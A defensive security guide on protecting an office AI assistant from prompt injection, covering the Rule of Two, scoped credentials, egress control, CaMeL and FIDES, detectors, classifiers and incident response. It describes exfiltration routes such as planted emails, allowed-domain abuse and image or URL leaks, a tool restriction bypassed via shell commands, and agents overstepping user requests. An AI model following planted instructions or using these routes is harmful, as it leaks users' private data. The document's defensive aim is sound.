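Suppose a planted email gets past every filter and the office assistant tries to send a contract to a stranger. The file store can still deny access to the contract, and the mail server can block the message. Both are ordinary software, so they can do this even if the model follows the email's instructions completely.

### Choosing which capability to give up

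Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the lethal trifecta. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not run without supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Property C is broader than the third part of the trifecta because it also covers actions that send nothing, such as deleting a file.

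In Meta's example, a spam message starts an attack on an email assistant. The developers could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, which removes untrusted input (A), or keep it away from real data, which removes access to sensitive information (B). They could also restrict its ability to change things or communicate externally (C) by limiting new emails to trusted recipients or having a person check each draft. For most companies, restricting C is the only option that leaves a useful product. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, also argues that the routes for sending data out are generally the easiest part to remove.

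An agent can change configuration during a session. In Meta's example, it starts with internet access and no private data, then makes a one-way switch that turns off communication before it opens internal systems. The office assistant could research a supplier online first, then lose web access before it reads the contract. Any instruction it picked up on the web would stay in its context and could still lead it to give a false answer, but it could no longer send the contract anywhere.

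Meta warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it. The rule also does not specify how to enforce each restriction.

### Least privilege and short-lived credentials

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its current task requires. An assistant that signs in as the employee breaks this principle, because it can open everything the employee can. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends tying access to the task:

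1. When the employee makes a request, the system creates a task token that records who asked, which agent is doing the work and what the task permits.
2. The harness exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that works for one resource and one kind of action, such as reading the inbox.
3. The mail server or file store checks the credential before it acts.
4. The credential expires when the task ends. A sensitive action outside the original task needs a new grant.

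The credentials stay outside the model's context, so planted text can't get the model to reveal them.

OpenAI illustrates the difference between access and authority with an agent that processes invoices. The agent detects that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, in which case a check on the payment alone would allow the renewal. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

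Access rules have to be enforced at the resource itself. Willison describes a flaw in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, which by default refused to open files that the developer had excluded. Only the file-reading tools enforced that rule, and the agent read a file of passwords by running a command instead. An operating-system permission on the file would have applied to both the tools and the commands.

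The guide also suggests comparing designs by an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome it can produce before someone or something else makes an independent decision. If the office assistant can draft messages but not send them, its maximum completed effect through email is a bad draft. OpenAI cautions that requiring approval before sending doesn't undo a sensitive read or close other routes, so the team also has to limit what the assistant can read.

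Narrow credentials work well when the request is also narrow. An assistant asked to "summarise my inbox" needs only permission to read mail. If the user says "deal with my inbox", the assistant could need almost any permission, so it will either keep stopping to ask for more or start with far too much access.

### Sandboxes and egress control

A sandbox restricts the files, network connections and other programs that the agent's code can touch. A harness doesn't provide this isolation, as OpenAI's guide points out, so the team has to set it up separately. Sandboxing protects well against code that tries to connect to an attacker's server, but much less well when the agent's job includes sending email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits outgoing email, where an injected instruction can still get the agent to send sensitive data in a plausible message.

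Egress control usually depends on a list of approved domains. The weakness of such a list is that the owner of a domain may not be the person who receives the data there. Willison collected two examples:

- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could connect to Anthropic's own programming interface. Researchers at Prompt Armor used this to have the agent upload a user's files to an account they controlled.
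- The default list for Antigravity's browser included a site where anyone can create an address and read the requests that arrive at it.

If outsiders can open accounts on an approved service, an attacker can use the service to receive stolen data. Where possible, the company should approve only its own account or folder on the service and stop the agent from using anyone else's credentials.

OpenAI's Codex has settings that restrict which domains it can contact and which types of web request it can make. Allowing only requests that fetch a page would stop an agent from uploading a file, but the agent could still send data in the page's address.

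Data can also leave after the agent has finished. In May 2026, Willison reported that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could contain external images, which could send data to an attacker when the user opened the message. A rule that allows only internal recipients would have let these emails through, and an agent's sandbox has no control over the user's mail program. To close this route, the company has to remove external images from any mail the agent writes.

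### Checking links before the agent opens them

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives a second reason, besides redirects, not to rely only on a list of trusted sites: a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

OpenAI therefore checks the exact address against an index of addresses that a crawler has found on the public web. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so an address it has found is much less likely to contain a user's private data. The agent can open addresses in the index automatically. For any other address, the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning first.

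This check supports Safe Url, a wider control on the sink, which looks for cases where information from the conversation would go to a third party. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses, and Safe Url is for those that convince the model. Safe Url either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. The same mechanism covers page visits and bookmarks in the Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research. Small applications that ChatGPT builds run in a sandbox that detects unexpected communications and asks the user for consent.

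OpenAI's check is meant only to stop the agent from quietly leaking private data through an address, not to guarantee that the page behind it is trustworthy. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Johann Rehberger's security blog Embrace The Red, calls the check a significant improvement but notes that small leaks remain possible, because an agent's choice between public pages can reveal a little information to whoever runs them. Rehberger suggests limiting this leak by preventing repeat visits to the same address within a session. He also warns that every product has to adopt the check, since an earlier version was missing from ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps.

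Anthropic uses a simpler rule for the tool that fetches web pages in Claude's chat product. The tool opens only addresses that the user typed or that Claude's search tool returned. Originally, it also opened links found on pages it had already fetched. Willison reports that Ayush Paul used this gap to extract a user's name, home city and employer, and that Anthropic then closed it.

A company that builds its own assistant probably has no index of the public web, but it can copy Anthropic's rule. Both rules will block some legitimate links, such as a supplier's link to a specific order, which won't appear in any search result.

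### Lockdown Mode

Some users would rather lose features than rely on checks like these. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for such users. OpenAI launched it for organisations in February and extended it to personal accounts in June. When it is on, ChatGPT browses stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also turns off Deep Research, agent mode and file downloads, and limits images in answers.

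OpenAI's Lockdown Mode blocks the last stage of data theft, when the data is sent out, but not the earlier stages. According to the setting's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, an instruction planted in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. The setting does not affect Codex's network access.

Connected apps are the largest gap. In company-managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable them, so the administrator has to choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises against using untrusted apps at all, and against write actions in trusted apps if an attacker might see the result. It rates reading from a trusted app as a medium risk, because this can bring in sensitive data that an attacker could steal by another route.

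Willison praised the setting because its restrictions don't depend on a model's judgement. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. That inference seems fair, although OpenAI says most users don't need the extra protection. An office assistant with similar restrictions could summarise mail but couldn't look up a current price, and it could reply to a supplier only if the administrator allowed it. Employees working on a confidential takeover might accept those limits, but a sales team probably wouldn't.

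### Asking a person to approve

Requiring human approval lets the agent keep its features, but people soon stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were in a general coding study. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

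The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real employee. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing these requests with a classifier. Even so, the falling refusal rate is strong evidence of approval fatigue. If office staff did no better than the testers, an approval step would reduce expected compromises from 15 a year to about 13.

Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the commands the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked just under 90%. In a separate Trajectory Labs test, none of 72 injection scenarios succeeded in ten attempts each against Claude models in auto mode. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 4% of scenarios.

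Willison accepts that auto mode beats constant approval requests, but doubts that it could catch a malicious program disguised as an ordinary project setup step. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. A sensible division is to let the classifier handle routine actions and have the employee review the few that the company couldn't undo.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they evidently read them. One request that covers a whole task may therefore work better than 20 small ones, as long as the software then restricts the agent to the approved plan.

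OpenAI's guide recommends that an approval request show the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, because a reviewer learns very little from the name of a familiar service. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* suggests highlighting where untrusted data came from and who would gain access to the information.

An employee can judge almost nothing from the request "Allow the assistant to send an email?" A better request would be "Send the Harlow contract, marked confidential, to an outside address that nobody here has written to before. The address came from an email you received today." The harness should write the request from its own records and the actual tool call, because a deceived model might describe the action misleadingly. The harness should also tie the approval to those exact recipients and contents, so that any later change needs a new approval.

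### Separating instructions from data

These controls can still let data leak to a permitted recipient. For example, a supplier could email the assistant an instruction to send over a competitor's quote. The reply would look routine because the supplier is on the permitted list and the employee was expecting to reply to them. To block the reply, the system has to track who may see the quote and prevent the supplier's text from determining what the assistant does.

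*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

- **Action selector:** the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results.
- **Plan, then execute:** the model fixes its tool calls before it reads any outside text.
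- **Map-reduce:** separate copies of the model each read one document and return a restricted answer, which the system then combines.
- **Dual model:** one model plans and uses tools, while another with no tools reads the untrusted text.
- **Code, then execute:** the model writes a program that carries out the task.
- **Context minimisation:** the system removes text that the model no longer needs, such as the user's original request, before the model writes its answer.

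The right design depends on the task. If the employee wants to know which emails are invoices, map-reduce works well, because a malicious email can cause a wrong answer only about itself. An agent that replies to those emails needs more freedom, and therefore a more elaborate design.

#### How CaMeL fixes the plan first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google published in 2025, combines the dual-model and code designs and adds labels to the data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain its parts. If the employee asked the office assistant to send last quarter's figures to the address in a supplier's email, it would work as follows:

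1. A "privileged" model receives the employee's request but not the email. It writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python: fetch the email, extract the address, open the spreadsheet and send the figures.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter gives the email to a "quarantined" model that has no tools. It stores the answer in a variable, and the quarantined model can't send instructions back to the privileged one.
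4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and its permitted readers.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the labels and either allows or denies the call.

A planted instruction can't add a step, because the plan exists before either model reads the email, but it can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The labels guard against this by recording that the address came from an untrusted email and that only certain people may read the figures. They also protect the competitor's quote, because the supplier isn't allowed to read it.

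CaMeL's guarantee holds only if the labels, the policies and the interpreter are correct. It covers only actions and data flows, so a malicious email can still produce a false summary. CaMeL also trusts the user's request, including any supplier's email the user pastes into it.

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% without the defence. Nikolaou and colleagues later ran CaMeL with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and no attacks, and it completed 49 of 97 tasks. In 22 tasks, the plans failed to do what the user had asked under both CaMeL and Nikolaou and colleagues' own extension of it. Both systems blocked another 17 tasks on security grounds. A company that uses a cheap model to write the plans could therefore see a much larger drop in completed tasks than the original seven percentage points.

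#### Labels without a fixed plan

Some tasks are hard to plan before reading the data. FIDES, a Microsoft design that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, lets the agent plan as it goes and uses labels to restrict its actions. Each piece of data has an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label, which can be the set of people allowed to read it. If S<sub>1</sub> may read one document and S<sub>2</sub> another, only S<sub>1</sub> ∩ S<sub>2</sub> may read a text that combines them. FIDES can then enforce two rules:

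- The agent may take a consequential action only if the decision and the details of the action come from trusted data.
- It may send data with permitted readers S through a channel with recipients R only if R ⊆ S, meaning that every recipient is a permitted reader.

Under the first rule alone, an ordinary agent would become nearly useless after reading one email, because all its later decisions would count as untrusted. FIDES keeps the email's text in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. If the plan depends on whether the email requests a meeting, an isolated model can read the text and answer yes or no. That answer gives the attacker one bit of influence, which a policy can allow. The company can also loosen the first rule for particular details, such as allowing untrusted text in the message body while still requiring a trusted recipient.

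Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The first column of figures below shows the number of successful injections after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly. The other columns show the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
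| Ordinary agent, no policies | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policies provide the security, and FIDES recovers some of the usefulness they take away. The simple average across the four settings is 84% for the undefended agent, 42% for an ordinary agent with policies and 50% for FIDES with policies. A stronger model, o1, used the variables better and doubled FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent to 16 points. Some of the remaining failures are intentional, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the first rule forbids.

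The zeros depend on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A company doesn't know which fields future attacks will use, so it has to mark everything an outsider could write as untrusted, and will probably block more legitimate work as a result. FIDES also doesn't stop an observer from learning something from which tools the agent calls. OpenAI's link check has a similar gap, because the agent's choice between public pages can leak information.

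#### Cost and adoption

Labelling every data source and writing the policies takes work, and the extra models add cost to each task. *CaMeLoT* checks the whole plan before the agent runs any of it, so the company doesn't pay to run part of a plan that the policies would reject. It can also enforce rules about order. For the office assistant, the rule AG(send ⇒ approved) would mean that on every possible path through the plan, the assistant sends a message only after somebody has approved it.

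In a simulated security team, *CaMeLoT* caught all seven deliberately unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose rules that CaMeL can't naturally express, so the result mainly shows what the extra check is for. *CaMeLoT* also treats loops cautiously and can reject safe plans.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* describes the design as a good fit for companies that can't retrain their models, but warns that features of Python make strong guarantees about data flow difficult. Microsoft made its own approach, FIDES, easier to adopt in May 2026 by adding it to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). Microsoft has also described prototypes that use GitHub Copilot's command-line agent. By Microsoft's account, though, most agents in use still rely on a defensive system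 prompt or a hand-made list of what to allow.

### Adding the controls to the office assistant

The team should add one control at a time and rerun the ordinary tasks after each, to see which control broke which task. The table lists the simplest controls first. Most of the tests use a scripted model, as the path checks do.

| Control | Routes it closes | Tasks it makes harder | Test that it works |
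|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived, read-only access to the task's files | Changed sharing settings, and theft of unrelated files | Open-ended requests | The file store refuses a contract outside the task, and refuses the credential after it expires |
| Sandbox without network access for spreadsheet code | Web requests and domain-name lookups by that code | Calculations with live exchange rates | A program inside it can't reach the team's server or name server, or open a file outside its folder |
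| Approved recipients only | Messages, invitations and forwarding rules that reach strangers | The first reply to a new supplier | The canary never reaches an unlisted mailbox by any of the three |
| No external images or previews in answers or in mail the assistant writes | Data in image and preview requests | Viewing a supplier's product photos | The team's server receives nothing when a tester opens the answer or the mail in each app |
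| Only links that the employee typed or the search returned | Data in web addresses | Opening a supplier's link to an order | A public test page opens, but the same address with a canary added does not |
| Approval for new recipients and confidential files | Transfers that the employee recognises as wrong | Urgent replies | The harness blocks a message without approval, and one that changes after approval |
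| Labels for sources and permitted readers | Confidential data sent to an approved supplier, and actions chosen by planted text | Following instructions in a document | The harness refuses to send one test supplier's quote to another |

The approval step makes the recipient rule less strict, because the assistant can ask about a new supplier instead of refusing outright. The team needs to test whether employees catch bad requests, as well as whether the approval box works. It can occasionally insert a harmless decoy request, as Anthropic's study did, and measure how many employees refuse it. If few do, the company should go back to a fixed list of recipients for confidential files.

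The first six controls still let data leave through search queries. Labels can block a query that contains confidential data, but they are the most demanding control in the table. A less demanding option is Meta's one-way switch, with the assistant finishing its searches before it opens any private file. The employee would then have to start a new session to check something online about a contract the assistant had already read.

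## Monitoring agents in use and responding to an attack

The office assistant's controls will sometimes fail, and the employee probably won't notice. The model that follows a planted instruction also writes the final answer, and the attacker can instruct it to leave out the theft. In most scenarios in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, attackers had to hide what they had done, and they still succeeded against every model. Data that leaves through an image request or a domain-name lookup may not show in the answer. A normal-looking inbox summary is therefore no evidence that the assistant did nothing else, so the company needs records of the assistant's actions that the model doesn't write.

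### What a trace should record

Ordinary security logs record that a program started, a file changed or a connection opened. In describing how it monitors Codex on its staff's computers, OpenAI (2026) explains that these logs don't show why the agent acted or what the user wanted. Codex can therefore export the user's prompts, the approval decisions, the tool results, and each connection that its network filter allowed or refused.

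The office assistant's harness should record at least the following for every task.

| Record | Example | What investigators learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of each piece of content | An email from an outside address, fetched at 9:14 | Where the attack came in |
| Tool calls with their arguments | A message with two recipients and one attachment | What the assistant did |
| Permissions used | A credential for reading the inbox, issued for this task | What else it could have reached |
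| Destinations | Mailboxes, web addresses and looked-up domain names | Where the data went |
| Approvals | Who approved, when, and the exact request they saw | Whether a person agreed to this action |
| Versions | Model, harness, system prompt, tools and filters | Which other runs share the weakness |

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data, defines common names for some of these fields. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the agent's version, the conversation, the data source, the model the harness requested and the model that answered. The two model fields can differ, as when Anthropic's filters passed some of Claude Fable 5.1's test runs to an older model.

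TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* points out that the standard records which software ran, but not who authorised the agent or under what limits. The office assistant's team would have to add those fields itself, for example by storing the task's credential ID with each tool call.

### Keeping the log from becoming a new target

A full trace contains every contract the assistant has opened and every password in the emails it has read, so anyone who gains access to the log can steal this data without attacking the assistant.

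OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends that monitoring software leave out prompts and answers unless the developer opts in, and warns that tool arguments and results may be sensitive. For live systems that handle sensitive data, it recommends storing the content separately, with its own access rules, and putting only a reference in the trace. Engineers who maintain the office assistant could then see tool names, times and errors, while only investigators could read the stored content.

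The company also has to decide how long to keep the text. A planted instruction can stay in the assistant's memory for weeks, so if the company deletes text after seven days, the original email may be gone before anyone looks for it. One compromise is to keep the text for 90 days and the other fields for a year. The harness should replace each password with a label before it writes anything, because investigators need to know which credential the assistant used, not its value.

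The assistant should have no way to read, change or delete the log. Software that reads the log needs limits too. OpenAI has an AI agent examine alerts and Codex logs before its security team reviews them, and those logs include tool results, which may contain an attacker's text. A company that does the same should give the log-reading agent only the tools it needs to write its report, and shouldn't let it close a serious alert by itself.

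### Signals worth watching

An action unrelated to the employee's request is the most direct sign of a hijack. *Beyond Zero* (2026), which describes a security design for large organisations, gives the example of a sales agent that tries to open a strategic planning document. The agent and its user both pass the ordinary identity check. A second check, which uses context, shows that the user works only on financial-services accounts in one region, while the document covers company-wide strategy. An apparently unrelated action is a weak sign of a hijack when the employee's request is broad.

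New destinations are easier to check because the team only needs a list of the mailboxes and domains the company has used before. Refused connections belong in this category too, because something made the assistant try to connect.

Unusual volumes, such as 200 files opened for a one-page summary, can reveal a large theft, but not a slow one if the team looks at each message separately. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) considers an attacker who extracts a password one character at a time, so that every reply looks harmless. Its monitor estimates how much each reply reveals and adds up the estimates over the conversation. It caught attacks that reply-by-reply detectors missed, although the test had only 50 invented conversations and the true leak could exceed the estimate. A company could make a cruder version by totalling how much the assistant sends to each destination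 over a week.

Canaries cause few false alarms, since no legitimate task should send one out. Chauhan and Revankar give a formula for how often they work when the agent can see m real passwords and k fake ones. If the attacker takes one at random, and the detector misses a leaked canary with probability β, then

P(detection) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β).

With four real passwords, one canary and a 5% miss rate, the chance of detection is 19%, and with 16 canaries it is 76%. The formula assumes that the attacker can't tell which passwords are real. If something in the text shows which one opens the database, the chance of detection falls towards zero however many canaries there are. An attacker who wants one particular contract may never touch a canary, so the lack of an alert is weak evidence that nothing has leaked.

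Some canary documents contact their owner's server when anyone opens them. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) notes that this fails if a service strips out active content, which is typical when a language model reads a document. The team therefore has to search an agent's outgoing data for the canary's text, but encoding the text would defeat a simple search. A fake password that raises an alarm when someone tries to log in with it avoids this problem, because the thief has to decode it first. The team can also give the agent a canary tool, a function that no real task needs and that only raises an alarm.

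The last signal is the score from an injection classifier. The classifier scores everything the assistant reads, which makes it useful but also gives it a great many chances to raise a false alarm.

### Ten hostile results in a million

Suppose the company's assistants receive a million tool results a day and ten of them are hostile, the same one-in-100,000 share as in the release estimate. If a detector catches 95% of hostile results and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, it will raise 9 or 10 real alarms a day and about 1,000 false ones.

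If π is the share of results that are hostile, the share of alarms that are real is

0.95π / (0.95π + 0.001(1 − π)).

With π = 0.00001, 0.9% of alarms are real attacks. At five minutes per alarm, the security team would spend 84 hours a day reviewing them, and an analyst who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99% of the time. Improving the detector's catch rate to 100% would hardly change these figures, because harmless results trigger almost all the alarms.

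One remedy is to require a second signal. Suppose 80% of hostile results, but only 5% of harmless ones, come from a sender or website that is new to the company. If the detector is equally likely to make mistakes on new and known sources, requiring both signals would produce about 58 alarms a day, of which 7.6 would be real. The detector would also miss about two more attacks a day. The gain would be much smaller if most false alarms came from unfamiliar senders, such as newsletters, so the team has to measure the two signals together.

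The other remedy is to check the assistant's actions instead of everything it reads. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of Codex in use at OpenAI, in which 720 of 10,000 actions needed to go outside the sandbox. The table applies that share to the million tool calls. It also assumes that 1,000 calls a day send something to a new destination, that 2% of hostile results hijack the assistant, as in the release estimate, and that the detector is as accurate on actions as on what the assistant reads.

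| What raises an alarm | Items checked a day | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious tool results | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 9.5 hostile texts |
| Suspicious tool results from a new source | 1,000,000 | 50 | 7.6 hostile texts |
| Suspicious actions outside the sandbox | 72,000 | 72 | 0.19 hijacks |
| Suspicious messages and requests to new destinations | 1,000 | 1 | 0.19 hijacks |

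Checking only actions outside the sandbox cuts the work by 93%, but a smaller share of the alarms are real because most hostile texts never lead to an action. Each real alarm matters more, however, because it means an attack is working. Restricting the check to new destinations leaves about five false alarms for every real one, which a small team could handle. That check would miss a leak to an approved supplier or through a trusted website.

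The company can store the other scores in the trace without alerting anyone, then show them to the analyst when an action raises an alarm.

### Detectors tested on agents' own tool results

Many detectors have a false-alarm rate above 0.1%. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 publicly downloadable detectors. Liu first replayed the correct tool calls from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. The replay used no language model and contained no planted attacks, so every tool result was certainly harmless. Liu then inserted published attacks and replayed the calls.

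At their default settings, the detectors wrongly flagged from 0% to more than 90% of the harmless results. The table shows four of the detectors. Its last three columns give the share of attacks caught when Liu set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of harmless text. BIPIA is a benchmark of attacks inserted into emails, tables and code.

| Detector | False alarms on AgentDojo, default setting | Caught on AgentDojo | Caught on τ-bench | Caught on BIPIA |
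|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

False alarms from the detector PIGuard would have stopped 59.8% of AgentDojo's tasks. In one case, it flagged a message confirming a password change. A company could easily have chosen PIGuard anyway, because Mozilla.ai compared nine detectors in 2025 and concluded from the BIPIA dataset that PIGuard was effective. However, Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's training data. The Horizon-Labs detector did best on both agent benchmarks without having trained on either, probably because its training data included structured tool results with planted instructions.

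The detectors ranked similarly on the two agent benchmarks by false alarms, but not by attacks caught. The team can also measure false alarms using only its own harmless tool results, though it needs many of them. Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on 339 AgentDojo results, which puts the 95% upper bound on its false alarm rate at 0.9%, or 9,000 false alarms a day in the example. To lower that bound to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 harmless results with no false alarms. Liu's attacks were fixed, so an attacker who adapted to the detector would get more past it.

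If the harness drops flagged text automatically, nobody may notice when a flag is wrong. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) warns that false alarms silently make an agent less useful. The employee would get a summary with one supplier's email missing. The harness should tell the employee when it has withheld something.

#### Detectors that read the whole run

*DriftNet* (2026) examines an agent's entire run instead of one result at a time. In a test on 1,722 runs, it missed 12 attacks and raised 14 false alarms. Eleven of the missed attacks had only one or two bad steps in an otherwise normal run. In nine of the 12, the tool result labelled as the injection point contained no readable instruction, so a person who checked only that result would have missed the attack too. This performance is impressive, but 14 false alarms in at most 1,722 harmless runs is a false-alarm rate of at least 0.8%,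 which is high for a company with few real attacks.

Zhu and Yang built a monitor, TrajGuard, from the attacks their automated attacker had found. It intervenes when a run starts to resemble one of those attacks. On AgentDojo, it reduced the success rate of every attack method they tried to near zero, and to 0.0% for their own attacker, while the agent still completed its ordinary tasks. The 0.0% is the least informative result because TrajGuard's patterns came from that same attacker. The method makes good use of red-team traces a company already has, but it needs to be tested against attackers who know about the monitor.

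Chauhan and Revankar also used probes to detect password theft before the model writes anything. Encoding the password doesn't help the attacker evade this detector, because it doesn't look at the output. On the open model Qwen-7B, the detector wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 8% to 18% for four methods that read text. The researchers knew where the passwords were in the prompt and describe the numbers as laboratory results.

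### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

A check that runs before an action can prevent a leak, but it delays the agent and has to judge the action using only what has happened so far. A later review can use a slower model, read the complete trace and compare many sessions, but it can't recover data that has already leaked.

A false alarm is also less disruptive when a check blocks the action than when it sends an alert to the security team, so teams can accept more false alarms from a blocking check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which the agent receives the reason for a blocked action and looks for a safer way to continue. A false alarm usually leads to one retry, and no analyst has to read anything. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

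Like Google DeepMind's action check, Anthropic's classifier doesn't receive the text that the agent retrieves. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations either, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. A fast first stage approves or flags each action, and a slower second stage reviews the flagged ones.

| Test set | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
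| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets through about three times as many of the invented leaks as the first stage alone. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly decided the user had agreed to it. The real actions came from an overeager agent and involved no attacker, so the 17% isn't a miss rate for injections.

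Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, and reports that its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on artificial attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety testing company, inserted into real coding sessions. On attacks that Apollo had held back, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

OpenAI's version, Auto-review, checks only actions that need to leave the sandbox. In the snapshot by Trębacz and colleagues, it approved all but seven of the 720 requests. The agent found a safer route in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so a person had to deal with three requests instead of 720. Auto-review refused 99.3% of invented injection cases that involved running remote code, stealing secrets or uploading data, but red-teamers still found ways to mislead it.

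Auto-review did worse in an outside test. In the evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs attacked GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with the same 72 scenarios it used on Claude. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review on. Auto-review therefore stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, far fewer than one would expect from the 99.3% figure. The tests differ in several ways, and Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards in OpenAI's. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review. Even so, a company should expect a reviewer to do worse against other people's attacks than against its developer's.

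Reviewing sessions afterward makes it easier to find harm that no single action reveals. Anthropic had a model re-grade flagged coding sessions from May and June 2026, scoring how serious the harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These sessions had already looked suspicious, so neither figure is the rate in ordinary use.

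For the office assistant, a sensible division is to check outside messages, web requests and changes to sharing settings before they happen, and to review reads, drafts and internal posts afterwards. The mail server could also hold messages to new recipients for ten minutes to give a slower check time to finish.

### Responding to an attack

Suppose an alarm shows that the assistant has sent a confidential contract to an unknown mailbox. The steps below are ordered by how much damage a delay would do, from most to least.

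1. Stop the agent. The team pauses the session, any scheduled jobs and the queue of unsent messages. It also removes the planted email from every other mailbox, since the attacker probably sent it to more than one person. It takes a copy of the sandbox before closing it, because closing it may destroy evidence.
2. Revoke credentials. This includes the assistant's own credentials, its connections to other services and any password that it read during the task. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends blocking outgoing connections, turning off automatic forwarding and making shared storage read-only. These measures work even if nobody yet knows how the attack got in.
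3. Preserve the trace. The team copies the conversation, the retrieved documents, the assistant's memory, and the versions of its model, prompts and tools to a place the assistant can't reach. If a vendor hosts the assistant, the team asks it at once to keep its own logs.
4. Find out what the assistant read and sent. Investigators start from the planted text and list everything the assistant opened and every destination it contacted after reading it, including domain-name lookups. If they can't establish what an outgoing request contained, they should assume it contained anything the assistant had read by then. They also search other employees' traces for the same text and the same destination.
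5. Clear poisoned memory. The safest method is to restore the memory from a copy made before the planted text arrived. The team also has to check documents, calendar entries and forwarding rules that the assistant created, since any of them could restart the attack.
6. Notify those affected. That may mean the employee, the supplier whose contract leaked and a regulator. The company's lawyers should hear about the incident on the first day because some notification deadlines are short.
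7. Report the attack to the vendor. The report takes the same form as a red-teamer's, with private data removed from the trace.
8. Add the case to the regression suite. The team stores the original text with several reworded versions, and adds a path check for the route by which the data left.

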